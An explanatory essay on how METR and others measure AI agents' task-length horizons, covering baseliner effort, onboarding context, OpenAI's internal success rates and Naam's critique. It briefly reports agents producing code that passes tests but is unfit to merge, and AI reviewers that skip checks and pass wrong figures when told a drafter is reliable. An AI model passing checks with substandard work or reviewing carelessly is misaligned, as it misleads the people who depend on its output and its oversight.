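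The author argues that even weak human results are a better standard than 50%, which has no known connection to what people achieve. The author also found that the stronger baseline delayed the projected date at which AI would match people at every task length only from early to late 2026. Comparing AIs with people at each length is a good idea, and METR's fixed threshold can't do it. But the measurement fell from millions of years to half an hour when the baseliners tried harder, so it mostly reflects their effort. The comparison would need people with a good reason to finish, especially on long tasks, where METR has the fewest baselines.

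### Long tasks are the weak point

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, or from most of a working day to more than eight working days.

Cotra, who now works at METR, counted 19 software tasks in the suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. With so few failures, a random redraw of the tasks that happens to miss most of these five produces a much longer horizon. The upper end of the interval is therefore usually less certain than the lower end. Many of the long tasks also have guessed human times, so their positions on the scale are uncertain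 too.

Horizons at higher success rates would be even harder to measure. METR estimates in its January notes that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

For very long tasks, it is also unclear whose time should count. Cotra points out that a team will usually finish a month-long software project sooner than one person would, so the project's human time could be the month one person would need or the week a team would need. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed using the calendar time of a large team, because it may better reflect the task's inherent difficulty. On that scale, a project that takes one person a year but splits neatly into two-week pieces would count as a task of a few weeks.

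METR's January notes raise a similar problem about supervision. People on long projects usually work with others and get feedback from a manager, so a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person who gets the usual feedback, or one who gets none for three years. METR's tasks at the time were all self-contained and involved no back-and-forth with a person, so its data couldn't show which meaning was correct.

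METR replaced the suite with TH2 in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, TH2 includes longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, the model has to design a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then score. Human time is harder to define for this task than for fixing a bug, because a person could hand in a design after a day or keep improving it for a month. The time depends on how good a design METR requires.

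The longest tasks in TH2 reportedly take up to 200 hours, or five working weeks. METR is reported to have recruited specialists individually for the suite, at $200 to $350 an hour, and to have formal baselines for only three tasks. At those rates, one attempt at a 200-hour task would cost $40,000 to $70,000, and METR would have to pay for failed attempts too. Three successful attempts, enough for a rough average, would cost at least $120,000. In the title of their account of the results, Kinniment and colleagues say that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

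TH2 allows for longer horizons, but the human times for its longer tasks rest mainly on judgement. If its estimates were no better than the ones Barry described, two in five of the tasks listed at 24 hours (three working days) would take less than one working day or more than nine. Errors in both directions would partly cancel across many tasks, but a shared tendency to guess too high or too low would remain, and three baselines are too few to detect one with any confidence.

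Difficulty may also rise at a different rate on these tasks. A month before TH2 appeared, Nguyen and Fithian warned that there was no reason in advance to expect the roughly linear relationship between human time and difficulty to continue past 30 hours. If difficulty barely rises between one-day and one-week tasks, as is the case between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement could take a model from one-day tasks to one-week tasks. If it rises steeply, models could keep improving for a long time while remaining at two or three days.

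## How much faster are people who already know the project?

METR's baseliners see a task for the first time when the clock starts. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do the work an experienced employee normally does in eight hours. The size of the difference depends on how much faster people work when they already know the project, which METR measured directly on a few small tasks for its 2025 paper.

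### The experiment on METR's own code

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (requests to fix or change something) from a code repository that METR uses to analyse its results. METR's staff needed this work done anyway, and the AI models couldn't have seen the solutions in training. One issue contained two unrelated requests, so there were six tasks. The researchers recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, gave the issues to outside contractors, and ran three AI models on each task five to 12 times.

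Maintainers graded the results as if they were reviewing a colleague's code. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it into the project as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | Ratio | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
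| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 16 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 5.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (1) | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 19 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

In issue 1, a charting program crashed because it tried to save an image to a location that didn't exist. Issue 8 was a single sentence saying that the bootstrapping "does not reweight runs". A maintainer would know which weights this meant and where to find the code. The contractor spent almost two hours on it and submitted a solution that still needed changes, so the true gap for this issue is probably larger than 5.7 times. Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten files. The maintainers found it the easiest, but it took a contractor an hour and a half, and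 the models failed it in about 30 attempts.

The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The table below gives a rough calculation of both predictions with METR's formula. It covers the four tasks that have both contractor and maintainer times, and uses a slope of 0.6 per doubling and the paper's horizons for the models: 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 for o1.

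| Model | Success predicted from maintainers' times | Success predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The actual scores include partial credit, so they are not exactly success rates, but no reasonable adjustment would bring them near the values in the first column. Kwa and colleagues concluded that time horizons may correspond better to the labor of people with little context than to that of people with a lot of context.

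Still, this conclusion comes from four pairs of times in one repository, with apparently one contractor per pair. One contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task. The maintainers' times also look rounded, which matters for such short tasks. The ratio for issue 1 is 27 if the maintainer took three minutes and 12 if they took seven.

The experiment also used three models from 2024, all with horizons under 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, should complete a 93-minute task about 85% of the time and a five-minute one almost always. Repeating the experiment with a model like this would require much longer issues to show which human time is the better predictor.

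The maintainers also graded solutions faster, averaging 3.5 minutes per attempt against eight for contractors, and agreed with one another far more closely. If a maintainer can fix an issue in five minutes and needs 3.5 to check an agent's fix, the agent saves the maintainer 90 seconds, even though the same fix would have saved a contractor more than an hour.

### Skill, field knowledge and project knowledge

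The maintainers may have been better programmers, known more about statistics and data analysis, or known more about this repository. Of these, only knowledge of the repository is context in METR's sense.

Differences in general skill could widen or narrow the gap. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make baseline times shorter than an ordinary employee's. But METR had also selected the maintainers, its own researchers and engineers, for this kind of work.

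Knowledge of the field clearly played a part. Some contractors didn't know DVC, a tool for managing data and the programs that process it, or needed a reminder of what bootstrapping is. A statistician who had never seen METR's code wouldn't have needed that reminder. David Rein said in his AXRP interview that a short script to process a data file might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and someone more junior 15 to 30.

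The experiment can't separate the three causes, because the two groups may have differed in all of them. Issue 11 comes closest to isolating project knowledge, because writing simple comments takes little skill and hardly any statistics. Yet its gap was the widest of the four. The models' failures also suggest that project knowledge matters, since the models could use the tools and techniques that contractors had to look up, but seemed to handle the larger context of a real codebase poorly. To measure project knowledge alone, METR could time the same people on similar issues before and after a month of work in the repository.

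In another test, Kwa and colleagues removed a little context from a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents. In the original version, the instructions named the report that contained the fact, and the files had meaningful names. In the altered version, the instructions didn't name the report, the folders had random numbers for names, and the files had names like "final". Human time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. So missing context can double the human time without making a task harder for an agent. This is only one task, but it is some evidence against a general link between agents' success and contractors' time.

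### SWE-bench Verified

A second comparison comes from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real issues from large open-source projects such as Django and Matplotlib. Its human times are estimates. Annotators judged how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and sorted the issues into four groups: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours.

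Kwa and colleagues gave every issue in a group the same time, such as 3.9 minutes for the shortest group and 120 minutes for the one-to-four-hour group. Horizons calculated from these times doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time was 143 days for models from 2024.

To check the estimates, METR had contractors attempt six of the issues. Four from the shortest group took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean was 33 minutes, over eight times the assigned 3.9 minutes. Two from the one-to-four-hour group took between two and three hours and averaged 132 minutes, a tenth more than the assigned time.

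METR's explanation for the short doubling time follows from this. Weak models mostly pass the easy issues, so if the times assigned to those issues are eight times too short, the weak models' horizons will be too short. Stronger models' horizons depend more on the longer issues, whose times seem about right. The trend therefore starts too low and rises too steeply. The individual horizons fit this explanation. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes, respectively.

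The eightfold gap can't be attributed to familiarity with the code alone. Nobody timed an engineer who knew the code, so the annotators' estimates for small fixes may have been too low. METR also didn't check any issues in the 15-minute-to-one-hour group, so its data don't show whether the gap narrows gradually as issues take longer.

### A fixed cost of onboarding

In both comparisons, the ratio is much smaller for longer tasks, while the extra time in minutes is more stable. On the four issues in METR's repository, the contractors needed 64, 76, 88 and 93 minutes more than the maintainers. The 93-minute difference was on issue 8, which took the maintainer four times as long as each of the others.

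This suggests a simple model in which an outsider first pays a fixed cost to learn the project and then works as fast as an insider:

low-context time = in-context time + onboarding cost

If someone who already knows the project takes time *t*, and an outsider needs extra time *C* to learn it, the outsider takes 1 + *C*/*t* times as long. The ratio is large when the job is short compared with the learning it requires, and approaches 1 as the job gets longer.

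| In-context time | Ratio if onboarding takes 80 minutes | Ratio if onboarding takes 8 hours | Ratio if onboarding takes 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 17 | 97 | 481 |
| 20 minutes | 5 | 25 | 121 |
| 1 hour | 2.3 | 9 | 41 |
| 8 hours | 1.2 | 2 | 6 |
| 40 hours | 1.03 | 1.2 | 2 |

In METR's repository, contractors took an average of 80 minutes longer than maintainers. When the model adds those 80 minutes to the maintainer's time, it gives ratios of 17 for a five-minute issue and 5 for a 20-minute issue, close to the measured values. This is a weak test, since the 80 minutes came from the same four issues. The first part of issue 9 would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't report a contractor's time for it. It took a maintainer almost four hours, so the model predicts just over five hours for a contractor, a ratio of 1.3.

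A later experiment offers a rough independent check. METR (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour, on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Maintainers had completed these issues in 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's formula predicts a pass rate of about 44% if contractors would have needed the same 1.3 hours, 30% if they would have needed 80 minutes more, and 17% if five times as long. A fivefold gap therefore looks unlikely for tasks of this length, but the result is consistent with contractors needing a modest fixed amount of extra time.

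However, these projects were unusually well documented, and METR had installed the necessary software for the agent, which removed part of the onboarding. The test was also more lenient than the grading in METR's own repository. None of the 15 solutions that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

These issues seem likely to be at least as hard as benchmark tasks of the same listed length, because their times come from people who knew the code. If an issue takes a maintainer an hour, a contractor would probably need longer. METR says in a footnote that one might instead expect the maintainers' familiarity with the code to mean the issues are easier.

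### Larger projects need more context

The model's weakness is its assumption that learning the project takes the same amount of time however long the job is. METR's contractors learned only enough about the repository to make one small change. A person who has to redesign the whole analysis would need to know far more, including why earlier designs failed and which other programs depend on the current one. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate that onboarding at a company can last from a few weeks to more than a year. If a 40-hour job requires eight hours of learning, a newcomer takes 1.2 times as long as someone who already knows the project, but if it requires 80 hours of learning, the newcomer takes three times as long. This ratio falls for longer jobs only if the required learning grows more slowly than the job.

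Soon after METR's paper came out, some readers applied the measured gap directly to the time horizons. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks that took a contractor 50 minutes, perhaps it could do only what someone familiar with the code does in three to ten. Others replied that the ratios were so large because the jobs took only a few minutes but drew on knowledge built up over months. They thought a newcomer to a month-long job might need two months, or six in an especially difficult field, but not five to 18. For a month-long addition to a compiler, already knowing the project might make someone two to four times faster, or hardly faster at all.

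The first side accepted that the ratio should fall for longer jobs, but still wanted to discount the horizons of the time, which were about an hour. If the fixed-cost model holds, both sides were right about the job lengths they had in mind. But neither had timed anyone on a month-long job, and the ratio at that length matters for forecasts. An in-context milestone comes 3.3 doublings later than a low-context one if the ratio stays at ten, but only one doubling later if the ratio is two.

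The model also implies that progress measured in in-context time would be faster than METR's trend at first and would slow towards it later. Suppose onboarding takes eight hours and an agent's horizon on such projects is 12 hours in low-context time. Someone who already knows the project would need four hours for a job of that length. When the horizon doubles to 24 hours, that person would need 16 hours, four times as long. If the SWE-bench Verified annotators' estimates were right for engineers who know the code, the 70-day doubling time may come partly from this effect, and not only from error in the estimates.

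Some knowledge is hard to get from reading, however long one spends on it. METR lists previous conversations and tacit knowledge among the things that real work draws on. A newcomer can read the code but may have no record of what the team agreed at lunch or which customer complained last time, and has to learn it by asking someone or repeating a mistake the team has already made.

One way to judge how much a job depends on unwritten knowledge of the project is to imagine replacing the worker halfway through with a capable stranger, who gets the notes and a short conversation. If the work would continue smoothly, the job needs little of that knowledge, even if it lasts a year. Many real jobs would probably be disrupted. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that METR's tasks are closed-ended and need no extra context, whereas real tasks are bundled together and hard to separate.

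### Which person should the agent be compared with?

*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* takes METR's experiment as evidence that the method measures the wrong thing. It argues that most software development requires knowledge of the project, so a forecast of when AI will automate it should compare agents with people who have that knowledge, on tasks that require it. METR chooses tasks that need little context, which makes the comparison fair but makes the tasks less like most software development.

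This is a reasonable objection if the question is whether an agent can take over an employee's work. But such a benchmark would be very hard to build, because METR would need people with months of experience in each project and would have to decide how much of their knowledge to give the agent. According to AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker also distinguished the two baselines at a 2025 conference, where he said that an expert new to a task differs from someone deeply familiar with the work.

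In METR's repository, the contractors' times were the better guide to whether an agent would succeed, while the maintainers' times show how much work a success would save the people who would otherwise do it. Issue 1 takes a skilled outsider 81 minutes, but an agent that fixes it saves METR only five minutes of a maintainer's time. This difference may help explain why experienced open-source developers, working in projects they knew well, took 19% longer with AI tools in early 2025. METR (2026) thinks it likely that the tools were helping them more a year later.

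### Can agents learn the project?

The gap between insiders and outsiders could also be a reason to expect faster progress. One argument, made shortly after METR's paper came out, is that agents started each task like a contractor on the first day only because they had no access to the team's emails, chat threads, plans or past discussions. They lacked access partly because this material is in forms meant for people and partly because sharing it is a security risk. Once companies solve these problems, agents should gain most of the benefit people get from onboarding, and perhaps more, since a model can read far faster than a person and no employee has read every message and every related project. Long, valuable jobs tend to need a lot of context, so METR's trend on low-context tasks would underestimate progress on them.

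The argument included a prediction that horizons would soon rise sharply above METR's trend, and OpenAI's o3 was indeed above it. But this is little evidence for or against the proposed cause. METR measured o3 on its usual tasks, which need almost no project knowledge, so the improvement must have come from something else.

The argument also depends on agents using the context they receive. The models in METR's 2025 paper often didn't look for it. In a task with an unfamiliar programming interface, agents knew the documentation was on the same computer, but they typically guessed the commands and opened it only after an error.

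Since then, developers have tried to write the missing knowledge down. More than 60,000 public repositories contain a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describes the project and its tools for agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. The study gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. It ran each task with the developers' file, with a file generated by the agent's own model, and with no file. It also tested generated files on 300 SWE-bench tasks.

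The generated files lowered success rates by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks, which could easily be chance. The developers' files raised success rates by 2.4%, which could also be chance, but they did significantly better than the generated files. Both kinds made the agents more expensive to run, and the generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%. The agents generally followed the instructions, so they explored more of the code and ran more tests, but this rarely turned a failure into a success.

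Later work has found much the same. In three Python projects, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no improvement in correctness from generic files, and its data rule out a gain of more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. With one way of supplying the context, agents did run a project's full test suite needlessly less often. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) points out that Gloaguen and colleagues tested whole files, so some kinds of instruction may help while others do harm.

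These results count against the idea that a short overview can replace onboarding, but they are weaker evidence about context in general. The developers' files in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues averaged 641 words, and an agent can work out much of what an overview contains by reading the code. Many of the original issues were also too vague to test, so the researchers had an AI model write a detailed description of each task, guided by the real solution but without revealing it. This removed one of the main obstacles newcomers face, because an agent with a precise specification has less need to know what the team meant.

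A better test would give an agent a year of a team's messages and design discussions, then a request as brief as METR's one sentence about bootstrapping.

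## Do agents do as well on real work of the same length?

Evaluators choose and prepare benchmark tasks, but AI companies can also look at the tasks their researchers give agents in everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report dated 18 November, estimates how often agents finish such tasks without help. In October, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

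The kind of work also made a large difference. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring models for signs of trouble during training, but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

### How OpenAI counts successes and hours

The November figures appear to rest on the method OpenAI described in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). An AI agent reads records of researchers' sessions with coding agents and judges whether the coding agent did what the researcher wanted. OpenAI then groups the tasks by the estimated time a human would take, which it uses as a proxy for difficulty.

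So nobody timed a person doing these tasks. The time estimates seem to come from the classifier too, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they refer to the researcher who made the request or a skilled newcomer. They perhaps more naturally refer to the researcher, who already knows the context, since the tasks come from projects already under way.

OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. This probably makes the agents look somewhat better than they are, because tasks with a clear outcome tend to be easy to check, and agents are good at such tasks.

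The two reports also treat human help differently. In September, OpenAI counted a task as successful even if the researcher had intervened, and reported that researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. It called this help "human steering", but its count doesn't separate messages that rescued a failing agent from those that answered a reasonable question. The November figure of 46% covers only tasks that agents finished without human help. If half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved help in October, the 35% unaided rate would imply a total success rate of about 70%.

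The tasks in the September report would take a human an estimated four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) reported this as the agents' time, writing that the tasks "took agents between four and eight hours". The agents may have taken much less or much more time, such as 20 minutes or two days.

### From success rates to a time horizon

Two success rates at different lengths are enough for a rough time horizon. Suppose that every task in the two-to-four-hour group takes 2.8 hours and every task in the longer group 5.7 hours, which are the geometric midpoints. METR's formula then gives the following horizons:

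| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is faster than the seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025 and close to the 143 days it found for models from 2024.

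The two horizons grew at such different rates because the agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. In October, each doubling of task length lowered the log odds of success by 0.46, compared with 0.69 in March and about 0.6 on METR's tasks. With a flatter curve, tasks have to be much shorter before agents succeed on 80% of them.

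The 80% figure is also less reliable than the 50% figure. Sixteen minutes is far shorter than the tasks in either group, so the estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape down to that length. The October 50% horizon falls within the shorter group, so it depends much less on this assumption. The March 50% horizon, 51 minutes, is below both groups, so the growth factor of 2.6 is only approximate.

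### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Three days after OpenAI's report, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that real-world data contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He compared 80% horizons derived from benchmarks with those agents reach on work inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress, the ratios were 111 and 114.

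Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document in which Google describes that model. In a second comparison in the same essay, Naam puts the benchmark horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the rough calculation above.

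The benchmark side of the comparison isn't a direct measurement. Naam estimated METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from its results on many benchmarks. The index makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. In simplified form, it assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, *α* how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and *σ* the same logistic function as in METR's formula. A statistical fit finds the values that best match all the known scores, and the rescaled *C* is the model's ECI. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a score of about 143 and o3, released four months later, about 147.

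To turn such a score into hours, one takes the models that have both an ECI and a METR horizon and fits a straight line:

log *h* = *a* + *b* × ECI

The line then predicts a horizon *h* for any model with an ECI, including models METR never tested. One can fit separate lines for the 50% and 80% horizons.

Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 are "model-matched", which presumably means that both horizons in each ratio belong to the same models. If the internal horizons are again 12 and nine minutes, the benchmark horizons would be about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models and 6.2 hours for Google's. The ratio of 133 compares OpenAI's agents with the best models available anywhere, so the model-matched ratio of 33 is a fairer test of whether benchmarks predict real work.

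Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. The rough calculation also gives slow growth for this horizon. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, so Naam's conclusion about the pace of progress depends heavily on the choice of 80%.

### What could explain the gap?

The factor of 33 is easier to understand as a difference in success rates. An agent with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours and METR's usual slope should complete 89% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed 46%.

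This table shows how much each of several possible explanations would lower the predicted success rates on its own. All rows except the last are rough calculations from the 6.6-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling.

| Assumption | 2–4 hours | 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prediction without adjustment | 89% | 82% |
| The benchmark horizon is 2.3 times too long | 80% | 69% |
| A newcomer would need 8 extra hours to learn the project | 72% | 68% |
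| A newcomer would need 40 extra hours | 44% | 43% |
| One task in five is impossible | 71% | 66% |
| Half of the solutions that would pass a benchmark's tests are not good enough | 45% | 41% |
| OpenAI's internal result, October 2026 | 46% | 35% |

ErnestScribbler found that horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 (second row) if all the human times were wrong in the same direction. An error of that size in the benchmark horizon would explain only a small part of the gap.

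Errors in the ECI are probably also too small to produce a 33-fold error in the horizon. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At three doublings of the horizon a year, one doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points. A 33-fold error is five doublings, so the ECI score would have to be wrong by more than 23 points, over twice the difference between o1-mini and o3.

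The straight line may be less trustworthy. An 80% horizon of 6.6 hours usually goes with a 50% horizon of 26 to 40 hours, and the best models' 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would go with a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours. METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it used before November. Naam's benchmark figures therefore depend on a relationship between ECI and horizons that nobody had been able to check at these lengths.

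The gap remains even if we use a measured horizon instead of an extrapolated one. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an 80% horizon of slightly more than one hour, or more than two hours with METR's alternative treatment of short tasks. That is about five to ten times Naam's figure for OpenAI's agents in October, eight months later. At least part of the difference must come from the tasks or from how the companies judge them.

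Naam added replies to three objections: that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of other companies, and that some tasks are impossible. Such a lead can't explain the model-matched ratios, because these compare OpenAI's and Google's models with their own benchmark results. It could explain some of the 133-fold ratio if an Anthropic model set the benchmark frontier. Naam says Anthropic has published too little comparable data to settle the matter, and criticizes the company for requiring METR to redact the strongest evidence from an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

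If the estimated times are for someone who already knows the project, OpenAI's tasks have longer baseline times than their labels suggest. In METR's small comparison, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, or about 80 extra minutes per task. Adding 80 minutes lowers the predicted success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks only from 89% to 86%. But OpenAI's research code is probably much harder to learn than METR's repository. If a newcomer needed a full working week to become able to do the task, and agents had the same difficulties, that alone would explain the whole gap on the shorter tasks.

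**What researchers choose to delegate.** Researchers don't hand over a random sample of their work. If they pick tasks they expect an agent to manage, the success rate overstates how well agents could do on the rest. They may also hand over tasks the agent will probably fail, because they lose little if an attempt fails. The median OpenAI researcher's agent use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, which suggests that few were limiting their attempts.

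OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate. The share of agents' work that went to monitoring runs and giving technical help had been growing since January. But the change in mix would have to be very large to explain the whole rise in the success rate from 25% to 46%. If all tasks were either inference code, with 25% success, or monitoring, with 79%, monitoring would have to go from none of the tasks to 39% of them.

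The difference between these two kinds of work is about as large as the gap Naam found. At the October slope, a task would have to be almost 40 times as long for the chance of success to fall from 79% to 25%. Comparing one kind of work at a time with benchmarks would be much more informative.

Real work can include impossible tasks. A researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver, or for the cause of a bug that doesn't exist. METR's original suite had few such tasks, since at least one person had completed most tasks in the suite.

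Impossible tasks especially distort an 80% horizon. If a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, an agent has to complete every possible task to reach 80%. Leaving out that fifth would raise the 50% horizon in the rough calculation for October from 2.2 hours to 4.1 hours, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44 minutes. The classifier has the same effect if it marks a constant share of successes as failures. But impossible tasks would have to make up almost half of what researchers delegate to explain the gap by themselves, which seems too many.

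A benchmark typically checks whether code works, while a colleague also cares whether it is readable, fits the rest of the project and comes with its own tests. In a 2025 study of 18 open-source issues, METR found agents passing tests with code that wasn't ready to merge. METR also says on its measurements page that performance drops substantially under "holistic" scoring, in which people judge the result as a whole.

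The problem has persisted with newer models. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent agents' solutions that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. If the same share of the successes predicted from the benchmark were rejected, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would fall to 45%, almost exactly OpenAI's figure. The close match is partly luck, because SWE-bench issues differ from AI research and OpenAI's classifier may be more lenient than a maintainer. METR cautions that the agents might do better with more human feedback or better prompting. Still, the calculation shows that an ordinary difference in standards can produce a gap as large as the one Naam found.

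If maintainers reject half of the passing solutions at every task length, an agent that passes every test still succeeds only half the time by their standard. It then has no 80% horizon by that standard, and the ratio of its benchmark horizon to its horizon on real work is infinite. Ratios between 80% horizons are a poor way to compare two sets of tasks with different standards.

By Anthropic's own assessment, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic weights tasks by human working time. The Rundown AI points out that this measure differs from OpenAI's, so comparing the 26% with the 46% doesn't show which company's agents are better.

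Several of these explanations probably apply. If a newcomer needed eight extra hours and a quarter of otherwise successful solutions weren't good enough, the predicted rates would be 54% and 51%, much closer to OpenAI's. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon doesn't directly tell us an agent's success rate at work. But the figures don't show that METR's measurements are wrong by a factor of 33, because the two horizons may be based on different human times and almost certainly on different standards of success.

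### Vague goals and results that are hard to check

METR's own November results also suggest that tasks of the same length can differ in ways that affect agents' performance. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents do somewhat worse on the more expensive tasks of a given length, and that their results on these tasks are closer to OpenAI's internal results. If these tasks cost more because they require a rare specialist, the finding is evidence that human time doesn't capture the skill a task requires. If they cost more because they require computing power for large experiments, agents may do worse because they get fewer attempts.

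METR has looked for other such differences since its first paper. In 2025 it scored its tasks for "messiness", giving a point for each of 16 features that make real work awkward, such as a scarce resource, an environment that changes during the task, or an unfamiliar situation. Agents did worse on messier tasks, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and clean ones. METR says on its measurements page that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and produces results that a program can't score.

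A vague goal can make a task harder for an agent without making it take a person much longer. "Make this function return the right value for empty files" and "find out why users don't trust this report" might each take an engineer three hours. An agent can check its solution to the first by running a test. For the second, it has to decide what would count as an answer, and it may work confidently on the wrong question.

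Training probably contributes to the difference. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can check each attempt. It is harder to apply when people disagree about what counts as success or must wait months to see whether an attempt succeeded, as when choosing a new research direction.

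METR's new suite includes two tasks of this kind, and models did poorly on both. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the results on open-ended tasks weren't surprising and that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

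Two tasks are too few to estimate a horizon for work that requires judgment. But an agent that never produces a useful design would have no 50% horizon on such work, even if a person could write a useful design in a day.

Results that are hard to check also reduce the time saved when an agent succeeds, because someone has to check them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates this effect for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from a range of professions. If a person reviews every output, GPT-5 can speed up the work by at most a factor of 3.6, even if it delivers instantly, because the review takes more than a quarter of the time the person would have needed to do the task.

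A reviewer can save time by checking less, but errors then get through. Lijo tested this with AI models that reviewed other models' drafts of short financial briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when given the true error rate.

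OpenAI also uses an AI to judge the work of AIs. Its classifier has a different job from Lijo's reviewer and may be more careful, but the experiment is a reason to compare a sample of the classifier's judgments with those of the researchers who asked for the work.

### Do agents save time for people who know the project?

An agent can complete a task without saving anyone time. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI tools save time in a randomized trial of 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 issues from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. They took 19% longer on issues where they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

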